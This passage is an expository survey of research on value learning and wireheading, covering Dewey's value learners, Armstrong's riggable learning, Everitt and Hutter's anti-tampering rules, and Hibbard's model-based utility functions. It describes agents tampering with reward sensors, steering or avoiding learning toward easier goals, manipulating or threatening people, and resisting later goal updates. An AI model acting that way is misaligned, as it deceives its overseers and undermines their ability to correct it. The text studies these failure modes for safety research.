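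Tim Tyler, who had started the thread, took a position between the two. He expected systems like Dewey's to tamper with themselves unless their builders took special care. But he saw some advantage in putting the scoring inside the agent, because designers can then build in the goal, whereas a reward maximizer has to work it out from the reward signal.

Welch also doubted that any machine could carry out the calculation, because the formula averages over every possible future up to the final step. Tyler answered that a machine could predict its future observations in broad terms, and only when it had a decision to make. Welch replied that predicting observations fully still means predicting the physics behind them, and that no machine small enough to fit in a cluttered room could predict where a ball bouncing around the room would be in 20 seconds.

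Shortcuts in the calculation may also introduce problems. *Value learners & wireheading* considers an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Its horizon moves one step further at each step, so its later selves will care about consequences that it now ignores. The discussion below the post compares this agent to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due after that. In two years he will worry about repayment, which spoils the plan, so he has a reason today to stop his future self from caring. Such an agent would want to change its program so that its horizon stopped moving. Dewey's agent avoids the problem because its final step never moves, but that also makes the calculation so large.

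The post's most useful observation is that the inner sum in Dewey's formula is itself a function of the history. If we write

*U*(*h′*) = Σᵤ P(*u* | *h′*) · *u*(*h′*)

then the value learner is an observation-utility maximizer with the single utility function *U*. It therefore inherits the earlier agent's resistance to rewriting its goal. It also inherits the earlier agent's weakness, which is that it will do whatever raises *U*. One way to raise *U* is to do well by the goal that the evidence supports. Another is to arrange for the evidence to support a goal that is easy to achieve.

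### Choosing an adviser to get an easier goal

Dewey addressed this worry in a footnote, claiming that an agent whose beliefs obey the axioms of probability cannot steer what it learns. He was relying on a theorem about learning from evidence. For any action *a*, with *o* standing for the observations that might follow,

Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) · P(*u* | *a*, *o*) = P(*u* | *a*)

The agent's current belief equals the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities. In the example above, the owner's answer will raise the probability of A to 1 or lower it to 0. The agent gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the average is still 0.6. The agent therefore cannot expect that asking will, on average, make it more confident in A.

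Suppose the agent now has two advisers. One always names goal A, which the agent can achieve completely, for a utility of 1. The other always names goal B, which it can only half achieve, for a utility of 0.5. The agent knows all this, and under its evidence rule either adviser's answer is conclusive.

| Adviser consulted | P(A) afterwards | P(B) afterwards | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one who names A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
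| The one who names B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent consults the adviser who names A. It has chosen its goal because the goal is easy, and it has broken no axiom. The theorem holds for each row of the table separately. If the agent consults the first adviser, it will certainly end up believing in A, so P(A | *a*) is 1 for that action both before and after the answer. For the second adviser, it is 0 both before and after. The axioms constrain the average within each course of action but don't require the averages to be the same across them.

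They are also consistent with the agent's original probabilities. Suppose that before deciding, the agent thinks it 60 per cent likely that it will consult the first adviser. Its overall probability for A is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, as before. The agent is still free to pick the first adviser.

Dewey needed a further assumption, that P(*u* | *a*) is the same for every action. This means the agent's choice of action must not in itself be evidence about which goal is right. Under this assumption the advisers are useless because their answers are predictable. The probability of A stays at 0.6 whichever of them the agent consults, so it has no reason to consult either. A careful designer could write an evidence rule with this property, but the axioms don't guarantee it.

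Armstrong showed that an agent can also steer its learning by refusing to learn. In his "sophisticated" version of Cake or Death, the agent has worked out that if it asks, it will hear that cake is right. It can still make only one cake, so asking is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it remains evenly split between cake and death and can cause three deaths, for an expected value of 1.5, so it avoids the question. If cake were the easier goal, it would seek confirmation. Armstrong listed methods that an agent with a good model of people might use, such as asking when they are tired, asking leading questions, or choosing between two versions of a moral dilemma that people tend to answer differently. It might also bribe or threaten them.

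### Rules against steering

Armstrong made the missing assumption a requirement, which he called conservation of expected ethics. For every action, the probability the agent expects to assign to each utility function in the pool afterwards must equal the probability it assigns now. The agent can still learn a great deal, but it cannot expect an action to move its beliefs in a chosen direction.

Armstrong then found a case that satisfies the requirement and still goes wrong. The agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and it will learn before it acts whether cake or death is the easy option. While it remains evenly split about which is right, it expects to make three of whichever is easy, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source is about to tell it that the hard option is right, it avoids the source, because after listening it would make one of the right thing,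 worth only 1. Yet its expected probability for cake is 0.5 whether it listens or not, because the situation is symmetric between cake and death. Armstrong therefore strengthened the requirement to hold given any fact the agent might learn, including which option is easy. He believed the stronger rule was new, but he did not know how to build an agent that obeys it, and he thought it might be too strict to be useful.

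His alternative was to pay the agent for changing its mind. Suppose it now maximizes *u*, and its designers may later switch it to *v*. At the switch its goal becomes

*v* − E(*v* | switch) + E(*u* | no switch)

where E stands for the expected value. If the agent expects 10 units of *u* with no switch and 3 units of *v* after one, the designers add 7 to its score. It expects 10 in either case, so it has no reason to resist the switch or to hasten it. The same correction makes it indifferent between possible new goals. But an agent that is indifferent to its future goals will also sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain by its present goal. Nor does it have a reason to look after the machinery that updates its goals, or to include that machinery in other agents it builds.

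In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to keep the agent learning by restricting its actions. In their model, a person observes the state of the world and sends a reward equal to that state's true utility. The agent doesn't know the true utility function and uses the rewards as evidence about it, but it can tamper with a reward before receiving it.

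They first showed that, without any limits, the value learner chooses exactly as a reward maximizer would. If the agent observes reward *r* in some state, it concludes that the state's true utility is *r* and discards every function in the pool that disagrees. The remaining functions all give the state a utility of *r*, so their average is also *r*. Welch's complaint was therefore correct, at least for this evidence rule.

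Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess agent that assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1 and 1/3 to one that values it at +1. Both functions value avoiding a loss at 0. The agent can lose on purpose and tamper with its sensor so that it reports a reward of 1. Only the second function fits that evidence, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good and values the plan at 1.

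Their remedy has the agent separately predict two rewards for every state that an action might lead to: the reward it will observe and the reward that an honest signal would show, given its beliefs about utility functions. It may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. In the chess example, the agent is certain that the doctored sensor would report 1, but it believes there is only a 1/3 chance that an honest signal would report 1, so it may not carry out the plan. Among permitted actions, losing has a value of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and avoiding a loss has a value of 0, so the agent tries not to lose.

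The main advantage of this rule is that nobody has to list the ways of tampering with a sensor. Everitt and Hutter proved that under the rule the agent has no incentive to tamper. In a simulation with 20 states, the agent usually had only untampered states left to choose from, while a reward maximizer always picked the delusion that gave the most reward. But their proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the signal has not been tampered with, and they only sketched how a designer could arrange that.

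### Learning about the world instead of choosing an answer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues treated the problem most generally in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). In their running example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor and will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. Whether following the recommendation counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

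| What the child believes | What the choice of parent affects | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Which answer the child gets, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | The career itself | Riggable |

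The last row returns to the example of the two advisers. An agent with a riggable process may even accept a loss that is bad by every goal it is considering. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every riggable process leads to a sure loss of this kind, either as it stands or after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

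Unriggable learning can still go badly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and gives it the goal of making that side win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it will want its opponent to win. The probability that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal.

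Uninfluenceable learning excludes this too. It requires that the right goal depend only on what the world is like, with the history serving only as evidence about the world. If *w* stands for a possible world, then

P(*u* | *h′*) = Σ P(*w* | *h′*) · P(*u* | *w*)

This is a precise form of Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal that the programmers' typed words be treated as evidence about something beyond the words. An agent that learns this way can choose which evidence to look at, but it can't change what the evidence is about.

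Armstrong and colleagues also give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose the agent's goal is whatever someone will write and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the message itself. If its goal is instead what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own message doesn't change the goal. In general, the designers pick a default policy, and the agent tries to find out what it would have learned by following that policy.

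They tested this in a small grid world where the default policy was to go and ask the mother. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The ordinary learner never asked, so it stayed evenly split between the careers. It went for the money, which it valued at 4.9, but scored −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it. The agent with the counterfactual goal went straight for the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary learner asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but scored 2.45 by the mother's standard, while the other agent scored 5.0. The experimenters chose to treat the mother's answer as correct, so these scores show that the method protects a chosen source of values but don't show whether that source is good.

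*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a similar solution, in which the agent predicts how its values will change by using a model that leaves out its own influence on the people who teach it. The post acknowledges that this is a strange kind of doublethink, since the agent knows it does influence them. It also proposes a simple test for any design, which is to ask whether pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains would raise the agent's expected utility.

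These fixes make it harder for people to correct the agent. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to decide in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. If they get this wrong, the agent will treat their later objections like a forged message in the envelope.

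### The pool and the evidence rule

Dewey didn't say where the pool of utility functions should come from. If the right function isn't in the pool, no amount of evidence will give it any weight. The functions also need a common scale. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change the behavior of an agent that maximizes only that function, but it can change the behavior of an agent that averages it with others. In the example with goals A and B, pursuing A at once was worth 0.6 and pursuing B was worth 0.4. If the designers rewrite B's utility function to run from 0 to 10, pursuing B is worth 4 and the agent switches to B, although it has learned nothing new about which goal is right.

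Dewey also left open how an agent should get from its observations to P(*u* | *h′*). *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives reasons to doubt one obvious rule, which is to assume that people prefer what they choose. In a psychological test called "Less Is More", a child points at a tray of five treats or a tray of two and receives the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule. An observer who inferred their values from their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

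Choices also don't reveal the reasons behind them, which an agent needs when circumstances change. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that people accepted the change because it took little from landowners and made air travel possible. An agent could not have predicted that acceptance from a record of people's earlier preference for unlimited ownership.

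More data and a preference for simple explanations do not solve such problems, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). If a beginner at chess leaves his queen undefended and loses, several pairs of planner and reward function explain his moves equally well.

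| What he wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| To win | Badly, as beginners do |
| To make exactly the moves he made | Perfectly |
| Nothing | He makes these moves whatever he wants |
| To lose | He acts as a beginner who wanted to win would act |

Observing him in more games does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and even then all the explanations fit his behavior.

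Simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, does not help either. Describing the man as a perfect planner, or as someone who wants nothing, takes little more than a description of his behaviour, which every explanation has to include. The sensible explanation is probably longer, since it also has to include exactly how he falls short of what he wants, though they argue for this without proving it. Even if they are wrong about this, the explanation on which he wants to lose is about as long as the one on which he wants to win, because it only reverses the sign of the reward function and reverses it back inside the planner. An observer who relies on behaviour and simplicity alone therefore has no grounds for preferring a person's values to their exact opposite.

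People still judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone could not have supplied these assumptions. Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem, because speech is also behaviour, and a listener has to assume that speakers usually mean what they say. Dewey had claimed that his agents could learn any utility function once designers told them what counts as evidence. For the agents to learn human values, the designers would have to write such assumptions into P(*u* | *h′*) themselves.

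## Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard submitted *Model-based Utility Functions* in September 2011, a few weeks after the conference where Dewey, Ring and Orseau had presented their papers. He wanted an agent that would not use the delusion box, and he took his idea from how he thought about his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were in the kitchen and, because he could not hear them, that they were resting. He judged them to be reasonably happy based on his mental model of the world, not on seeing or hearing them. A film about happy dogs would not have changed his judgement, because he knows that films are make-believe.

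Hibbard proposed that designers build agents that first infer a model of their environment from their interaction history and then compute utility from the states of that model.

### From history to model to utility

Hutter's agent spreads its belief over every program that fits its history. Hibbard's agent settles on one program, which can make random choices. He suggested forms that researchers already knew how to learn from data, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables with rules for how each one depends on the others and on the past. The agent picks the program *q* that makes

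P(*h* | *q*) · 2^(−|*q*|)

as large as possible. P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* produces the observations in the history *h* in response to the agent's actions, and |*q*| is the program's length in bits. The first factor favours programs that fit the history, and the second favours short ones.

Hibbard's example of the first factor is a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair-coin program produces them with probability 0.125, so the agent prefers that program if it is even one bit shorter. After 100 observations, 80 of them ones, the biased program gives the sequence about 230 million times the probability that the fair-coin program does, enough to outweigh 27 extra bits of program length.

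Nobody knows an algorithm that always finds the best program, so a real agent would have to search a limited set. Hibbard proved that if the agent accepts a good model instead of the best one, it can compute its utility function in a finite number of steps.

The model also has internal states that the agent may not observe, such as where the dogs are. Let *z* be a possible history of those states, and let *g*(*h*, *z*) be the score the designers give to the two histories together. The utility of *h* is then

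*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *g*(*h*, *z*)

where the sum runs over every *z* the model allows. One of Hibbard's examples is a utility function that equals 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If the model gives a 0.9 probability that he is healthy, the utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

This calculation has to include the agent's actions. Suppose the agent's camera shows John jogging. In one history the agent pointed the camera at him, and in another it played an old recording into the camera. The observations are identical, but an agent that has experimented with recordings has learned that playing one doesn't affect the person shown. Its model might assign a 0.98 probability that John is healthy in the first history, but leave the probability at its earlier value of 0.7 in the second. Hibbard points out that if the calculation left out actions, the agent could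 not take into account that it had blocked its own view.

Because the agent starts without a model, Hibbard gives it a training utility function that makes it explore until some step *M*, when it switches to the model-based function. He expected real-world agents to keep learning afterwards.

### Predicting a value the agent can see

Hibbard's second worked example, the easier of the two, has an environment with a variable *s* that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, and then the environment draws a new value at random. Two hidden variables act as a counter that times the draws. The agent sees *s* directly unless it turns on a simple delusion box, which shows the agent any value it chooses. At each step the agent makes a guess, and it gets a utility of 1 if the guess matches the value of *s* at the next step.

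During training the agent can discover that *s* is separate from what it sees. If it uses the box for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back, so something outside the agent must have stored it.

| What happens to *s* at the next step | Chance of a correct guess with the box off | Chance with the box always on |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its value (3 steps in 4) | 1 | 0.5 |
| The environment draws a new value (1 step in 4) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
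| Average | 0.875 | 0.5 |

With the box off, the expected utility is (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If the agent leaves the box on, it loses track of *s* and is right only half the time, so it does better with the box off.

The figure of 0.875 assumes the agent has just seen *s* when it guesses. In the framework Hibbard uses, the agent acts before it observes at each step, so it has to predict two steps ahead of its latest observation. A draw then comes in between on two steps out of four, which lowers the average to 0.75, still well above 0.5.

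The example also makes its comparison with an agent that never turns the box off. An agent that knows when the draws happen needs to look only once after each draw, and could spend the other three steps in the box without doing any worse. The example therefore shows that the agent has a reason not to leave the box on permanently, but not that it will never use the box.

### Inferring a value the agent cannot see

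Hibbard's other example has three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new *s* is true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true at the previous step, except that 1 time in 100 it gets the opposite value. The agent sees *s* and *v* but never *r*, and it gets a utility of 1 when its guess matches *r*. It can again replace what it sees with values it chooses.

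The agent first has to work out that *r* exists. The two visible variables usually run through a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they cannot produce a cycle that long by themselves, and the environment must contain at least one more variable. Hibbard wrote a short program that tested 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the pattern. He argues that the agent is very likely to learn these rules, but does not claim certainty. For example, the 1-in-100 failures might coincide by chance with one of the agent's actions, and the agent might then conclude that its action causes them.

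An agent that has learned the rules can predict *r* for a while without observing it. But it does not see failures that occur while the box is on, and each one can make its later predictions wrong. The rules of the example imply the following chances.

| Steps in a row with the box on | Chance that the next guess is correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 0.72 |
| 350 | 0.51 |

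In this example, even one step in the box lowers the agent's utility, so it avoids the box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives success rates of 0.99 for an agent that keeps watching and 0.5 for one that does not. The first figure is slightly too low, because *r* is a copy of the *s* that the agent saw one step earlier.

### When looking is worth the trouble

Hibbard generalized from the two examples that an agent maximizing a model-based utility function has to keep observing, because it needs accurate estimates of the state of the world. However, in both examples the agent's only goal is to guess correctly, so information is bound to be valuable. For a goal such as John Smith's health, information is valuable only if the agent can use it.

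Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that John is ill. The agent may have a drug that would cure him if he is ill but make him ill if he is well.

| | Expected utility if the agent looks | Expected utility if it does not look |
|---|---|---|
| It has the drug | 1 | 0.7 |
| It has no drug | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Looking is useful to an agent that has the drug, because it can then treat John only when he needs it. Without the drug, the agent has no reason to look, since looking does not change his chances. It also has no reason to deceive itself, because a recording of a healthy John would leave its estimate at 0.7. A model-based utility function can thus remove the benefit of self-delusion without always giving the agent a reason to avoid deluding itself.

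Hibbard recognized a related limit. If the world is deterministic, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything that will happen and gains nothing from further observation. He relied on the real universe being random enough to prevent this. He also acknowledged that his case rested on examples, not a general proof.

Hibbard expected that model-based utility functions might motivate agents to increase their ability to observe, and he presented this as an advantage. But where information is valuable, an agent may want a great deal of it. For example, an agent responsible for John's health could have good reason to fill his house with cameras.

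### Why the agent keeps its utility function

An agent that avoids delusion under its present utility function might still replace that function with one that favours delusion. Hibbard's Proposition 4 rules this out under three assumptions. He describes the agent by a policy π, which looks at the history and chooses both an action and the policy to use next. Keeping the same policy means choosing π again, and rewriting the utility function means choosing a different one. If π chooses action *a′* and next policy π′ after history *h*, its value is

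*v*(π, *h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ · *v*(π′, *ha′*)

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The value after an action is the average over the observations that might follow, as in Hutter's framework. The agent, which Hibbard calls π\*, always chooses the action and next policy with the highest combined value. The proposition states that π\* always chooses itself as the next policy.

The first assumption is that the discount is constant, so the agent will weigh the future tomorrow the same way it does today. An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't meet this condition and may want to restrain its later self.

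The second is that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program. Suppose a doctor who can read the program offers to cure John Smith if the agent rewrites itself to value stamps. Accepting might then score higher than refusing under the agent's current utility function.

The third is that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so it keeps its current policy in a tie.

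The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, another policy π′ has a strictly higher value than π\*. A policy's value is an average over possible observations, so π′ must do strictly better after at least one of them. There, the two policies have the same history and therefore the same current utility, so any advantage of π′ must come from its next choice of action and policy. But π\* by definition makes the best possible choice there, so π′ cannot do better.

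The agent can still improve its predictions, because it learns its model from its history through a process its designers built in. The proposition also doesn't depend on the utility function being model-based. A reward maximizer that met the assumptions would keep its goal too, and would continue using the delusion box.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, pointed out that Hibbard had shown only that one of the optimal policies does not modify itself. Other optimal policies might still do so, and only his tie-breaking rule excludes them. The paper proved the stronger result that every optimal policy is essentially non-modifying along the histories it produces. This result requires an agent that foresees how a modification would change its behaviour and judges the consequences by its present utility function.

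They illustrate the danger with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. If the agent judged the future by whatever utility function it would have by then, this command would be its best action.

Hibbard later described a conflict that his proposition does not cover. As the agent's model improves, the utility function computed from it changes. In the 2012 formula, a single history *h* both determines the model and is scored. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* separates these roles, so that the agent scores every imagined future using the model learned from the history so far. Such an agent may try to remove later updates to its utility function, for the same reason that the machine in Hibbard's 2004 design might prevent the retraining of its recognizer.

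### Matching a description to a learned model

Designers have to write a model-based utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they cannot refer to the model's variables by name. Instead, they have to write a description that an algorithm can match to part of the learned model. In the example with the hidden variable, the description "the environment variable that is not observed" picks out *r* only because Hibbard's environment has exactly one unobserved variable.

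Hibbard distinguished three situations by how much designers know about the environment. In chess, they know it completely and can program the model themselves. They know less about the physical world, but they can describe a person by name, address, photographs and recordings, or a business by its buildings, employees and debts. If they know nothing about the environment, they cannot define a model-based utility function. Hibbard argued that a reward signal would not solve this problem, because relying on one already assumes that the environment provides accurate information about what the agent should do.

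Hibbard leaves the matching to other research, noting that work on recognizing people and objects was already active. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent either fails or keeps exploring until something does. A wrong match could do more harm than a failed one. Suppose the description of John's health matches an entry in his medical record, because the two have always agreed in the agent's experience. The agent could then raise its utility by editing the record, even though its observations and model would be accurate. Yudkowsky's 2006 objection to Hibbard, that examples do not determine which category a machine learns, applies to this kind of matching as much as it did to smiling faces.

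### When a goal's objects drop out of the model

A match can also fail later, when the agent adopts a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of objects and states that an agent uses to describe the world. He gave the example of an agent designed to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case the agent can't tell which states its goal favours. Soares later described the same difficulty for his diamond-making machine.

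One way to avoid the problem, used in AIXI, is to define the agent's goal entirely in terms of its observations, which remain the same kind of thing when its model changes. De Blanc rejected this approach because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it. Hibbard wanted utility to depend on a model for the same reason.

de Blanc's solution was to translate the new model into the old one. Let *U* be the utility function on the old states, and let φ be a map that assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The agent scores a new state by the average of *U* over that distribution. To find φ, a program searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a state from the new model to the old one, predicts the result of an action there and translates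 back, it should get nearly the same answer as if it had used the new model throughout. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. This is the best translation that his program found in ten runs:

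| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent's goal carries over cleanly because the fifth square is now the right-hand end, but a goal about the middle of the corridor would not. If the agent had wanted to stand on the old square 2, the new square 2 would have a utility of 1 and the new square 3 a utility of about 0.5, although nobody decided that standing on the new square 3 was half as good.

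de Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models. The forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* contains two further criticisms. One reader thought that the choice of an ontology raised so many hard philosophical questions that looking for a specific algorithm was premature. Another asked why de Blanc had measured the distance between models with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another, which can give a different answer when the two distributions swap places.

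Hibbard's approach has some advantage here because it keeps the original description and can match it again to each new model. He expected that the match might change as the agent learned, but the new model still has to contain something that fits. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, observes that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models. John Smith's health does not appear in a list of particles, so an agent that moves to a more fundamental physics must also keep its everyday picture of people or be able to reconstruct it.

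### Utility functions that reward delusion

In an appendix to their 2016 paper on value reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter give a simple formal version of Hibbard's argument and find a gap in it. They divide the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion, which records what the agent has done to its sensors. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, the delusion drops out of the expected utility calculation, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with its sensors. They compare such an agent to someone who refuses to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which offers pleasant illusions to people who give up the real world.

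But computing utility from states of the world does not by itself prevent self-delusion. A sensor is also part of the world, so a utility function can depend on the state of the world and still score the sensor's reading. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, utility is the reward the agent receives after any tampering, so the agent gets the maximum by fixing its sensor at 1.

In a footnote, they report Hibbard's private reply that his model-based utility functions are "different in spirit" from the functions in their appendix. They answered that a similar argument against self-delusion seems to apply to both.

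Hibbard's reply is reasonable as an account of what he intended, since he wanted designers to describe things such as people and their health rather than sensor readings. But his own example with the visible variable shows that the two are easy to confuse. The description "the environment variable that is observed" is supposed to match *s*. If it matched the agent's observation of *s* instead, the agent could turn on the box, make the observation agree with its previous guess, and get a utility of 1 at every step instead of 0.875. The agent avoids delusion only if the matching algorithm distinguishes a thing from the agent's observation of it.

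Everitt and Hutter noted that this matters for value learners too. If a value learner's pool of utility functions includes one that measures utility by the reward received, that function will fit every reward, even one the agent has tampered with, so no evidence can count against the function. They thought such functions might have too low a prior probability to affect the agent's choices. They also showed that if a utility function depends only slightly on the state of the sensors, the incentive to tamper is correspondingly small.

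The need to write the utility function by hand has been considered the main drawback of Hibbard's approach. Writing one is difficult for a vague goal such as making people happy. It is harder still if the agent's model is a neural network whose internal states its designers can't interpret, because the utility function takes those states as input.

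## Hibbard's two-stage design for learning human values before acting

An agent needs a description of what to value before it can compute utility from a learned model. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard proposed that a machine learn this description from people. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because learning human values accurately takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only if it already knows those values. He therefore divided the work between two agents. A modelling agent only learns a model of the world and the people in it, and an acting agent takes over once the model is ready.

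The paper won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best safety paper at that year's AGI conference. Hibbard (2019) writes in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* that it has since been largely forgotten.

### Why people cannot write their values down

Hibbard took his evidence that people cannot state their own values from Muehlhauser and Helm's survey of psychology. In one study they describe, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked him to explain his choice. Very few of the men noticed the swap. The rest readily explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, for instance by praising the woman's smile when the woman they had chosen looked solemn.

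They also describe a patient whose two brain halves were no longer connected. Researchers showed the word "walk" to the right half only, and he got up and walked away. When they asked him why, he answered with the left half, which had not seen the word, and said he wanted a drink from the fridge. People also struggle to explain their moral judgements, which shift with influences they overlook, such as the smell of fresh bread.

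This evidence shows that people explain their choices badly, but their choices may still reveal what they want. The men in the photograph study did prefer one face, even if they could not say why. Hibbard relied on this difference between choosing and explaining when he compared values with language. Translation programs based on rules written by linguists had worked poorly, while programs that learned statistically from large samples of human language worked better. He thought a machine might likewise learn values from many particular judgements, without anyone stating the rule behind them.

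The comparison with translation is weaker for unfamiliar situations. Designers can check a machine's translation against a human translator's, but they have no such standard for a future nobody has lived in. Muehlhauser and Helm thought learning ethics from cases was unsafe for a similar reason, since a superintelligent machine would create circumstances unlike any in its training. They favoured the kind of extrapolation Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004, partly because it might resolve the contradictions among a person's desires.

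### An agent that only models the world

The modelling agent observes people and their surroundings for a period that its designers choose. It then reports the program *q* that best explains the history *h* it has observed, which is the one that makes

P(*h* | *q*) · 4^(−|*q*|)

as large as possible. This is nearly the same rule as in Hibbard's earlier paper, which had no algorithm that always finds the best program. Hibbard now considered only programs with finite memory, and his Proposition 1 states that a computer can find the best of these in a finite number of steps.

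The proof uses a program that lists the observations in order. This program reproduces the history with certainty, so if it is *n* bits long, it scores 4⁻ⁿ. Any longer program scores less, even if it fits just as well, so the best program has at most *n* bits and the agent can find it by trying every program up to that length. This is possible only in principle, because a list of 100 yes-or-no observations takes at least 100 bits, which leaves more than 10³⁰ programs to try.

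Proposition 2 states that the modelling agent will report its model accurately and take no unintended actions. Suppose two programs of equal length remain. Program A gives the history a probability of 0.02 and program B gives it 0.01, but people who read a report of B would reward the agent with more computers. The agent still reports A. Its score depends only on the program and the history, and the history is complete before it reports, so nothing people do afterwards can raise the score. The agent also makes no predictions about the effects of its report, because it lacks the part of Hutter's framework that compares actions by their consequences. Hibbard conceded that this might seem obvious but thought it worth proving because unintended behaviour can be subtle.

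Hibbard's proof holds for the agent as he defined it, but "accurately" means only that the agent reports the program with the highest score. That program may still mispredict how people would judge situations the agent never observed.

Choosing a single program also discards uncertainty. Suppose one program, with a probability of 0.51, implies that a patient wants to hear bad news, and another, with a probability of 0.49, implies that he does not. The acting agent will treat the first as certain, whereas Dewey's value learner would weigh both and might ask the patient. In his 2019 essay, Hibbard wrote that his agent gives some probability to every logically possible preference. This is true of the prior, so a rejected program can still be chosen later if new evidence supports it, but the agent acts on only one program at a time.

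### The surrogates

The model must predict how people respond to a machine's actions, so the history must include such actions. But the modelling agent is safe only because it does not act. Hibbard therefore proposed having many other AI agents act in its place. These surrogates have human-level ability, and they talk and communicate visually with people while the modelling agent watches.

Hibbard simply assumed that the surrogates are safe. His design makes the chicken-and-egg problem smaller, since building a safe machine of human ability may be much easier than building a safe superintelligence. But the problem remains, because designers would still have to give that machine acceptable goals before anyone has learned human values.

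In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard added a safeguard. Each surrogate communicates with only one person and never with other surrogates, so none can build a model of society and learn to manipulate it. This prevents the surrogates from planning together, but each may still have great influence over the person it talks to every day. If everyone's surrogate is a copy of the same program, the copies may also share a flaw and push everyone in the same direction without communicating. For example, surrogates that make people care less about privacy would change the values that the modelling agent then records.

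The surrogates' limited ability creates another difficulty. They can teach the modelling agent how people respond to conversation, but the acting agent may be able to reorganize an economy, and it would have to predict the results from a history that contains nothing similar.

### Asking modelled people about the future

In Hibbard's design, the acting agent learns human values by talking to the simulated people in the model, much as the surrogates talked to the real ones. It asks each simulated person to rate each future it considers between 0 and 1. Hibbard did not expect anyone to find these values by inspecting the model's internal states.

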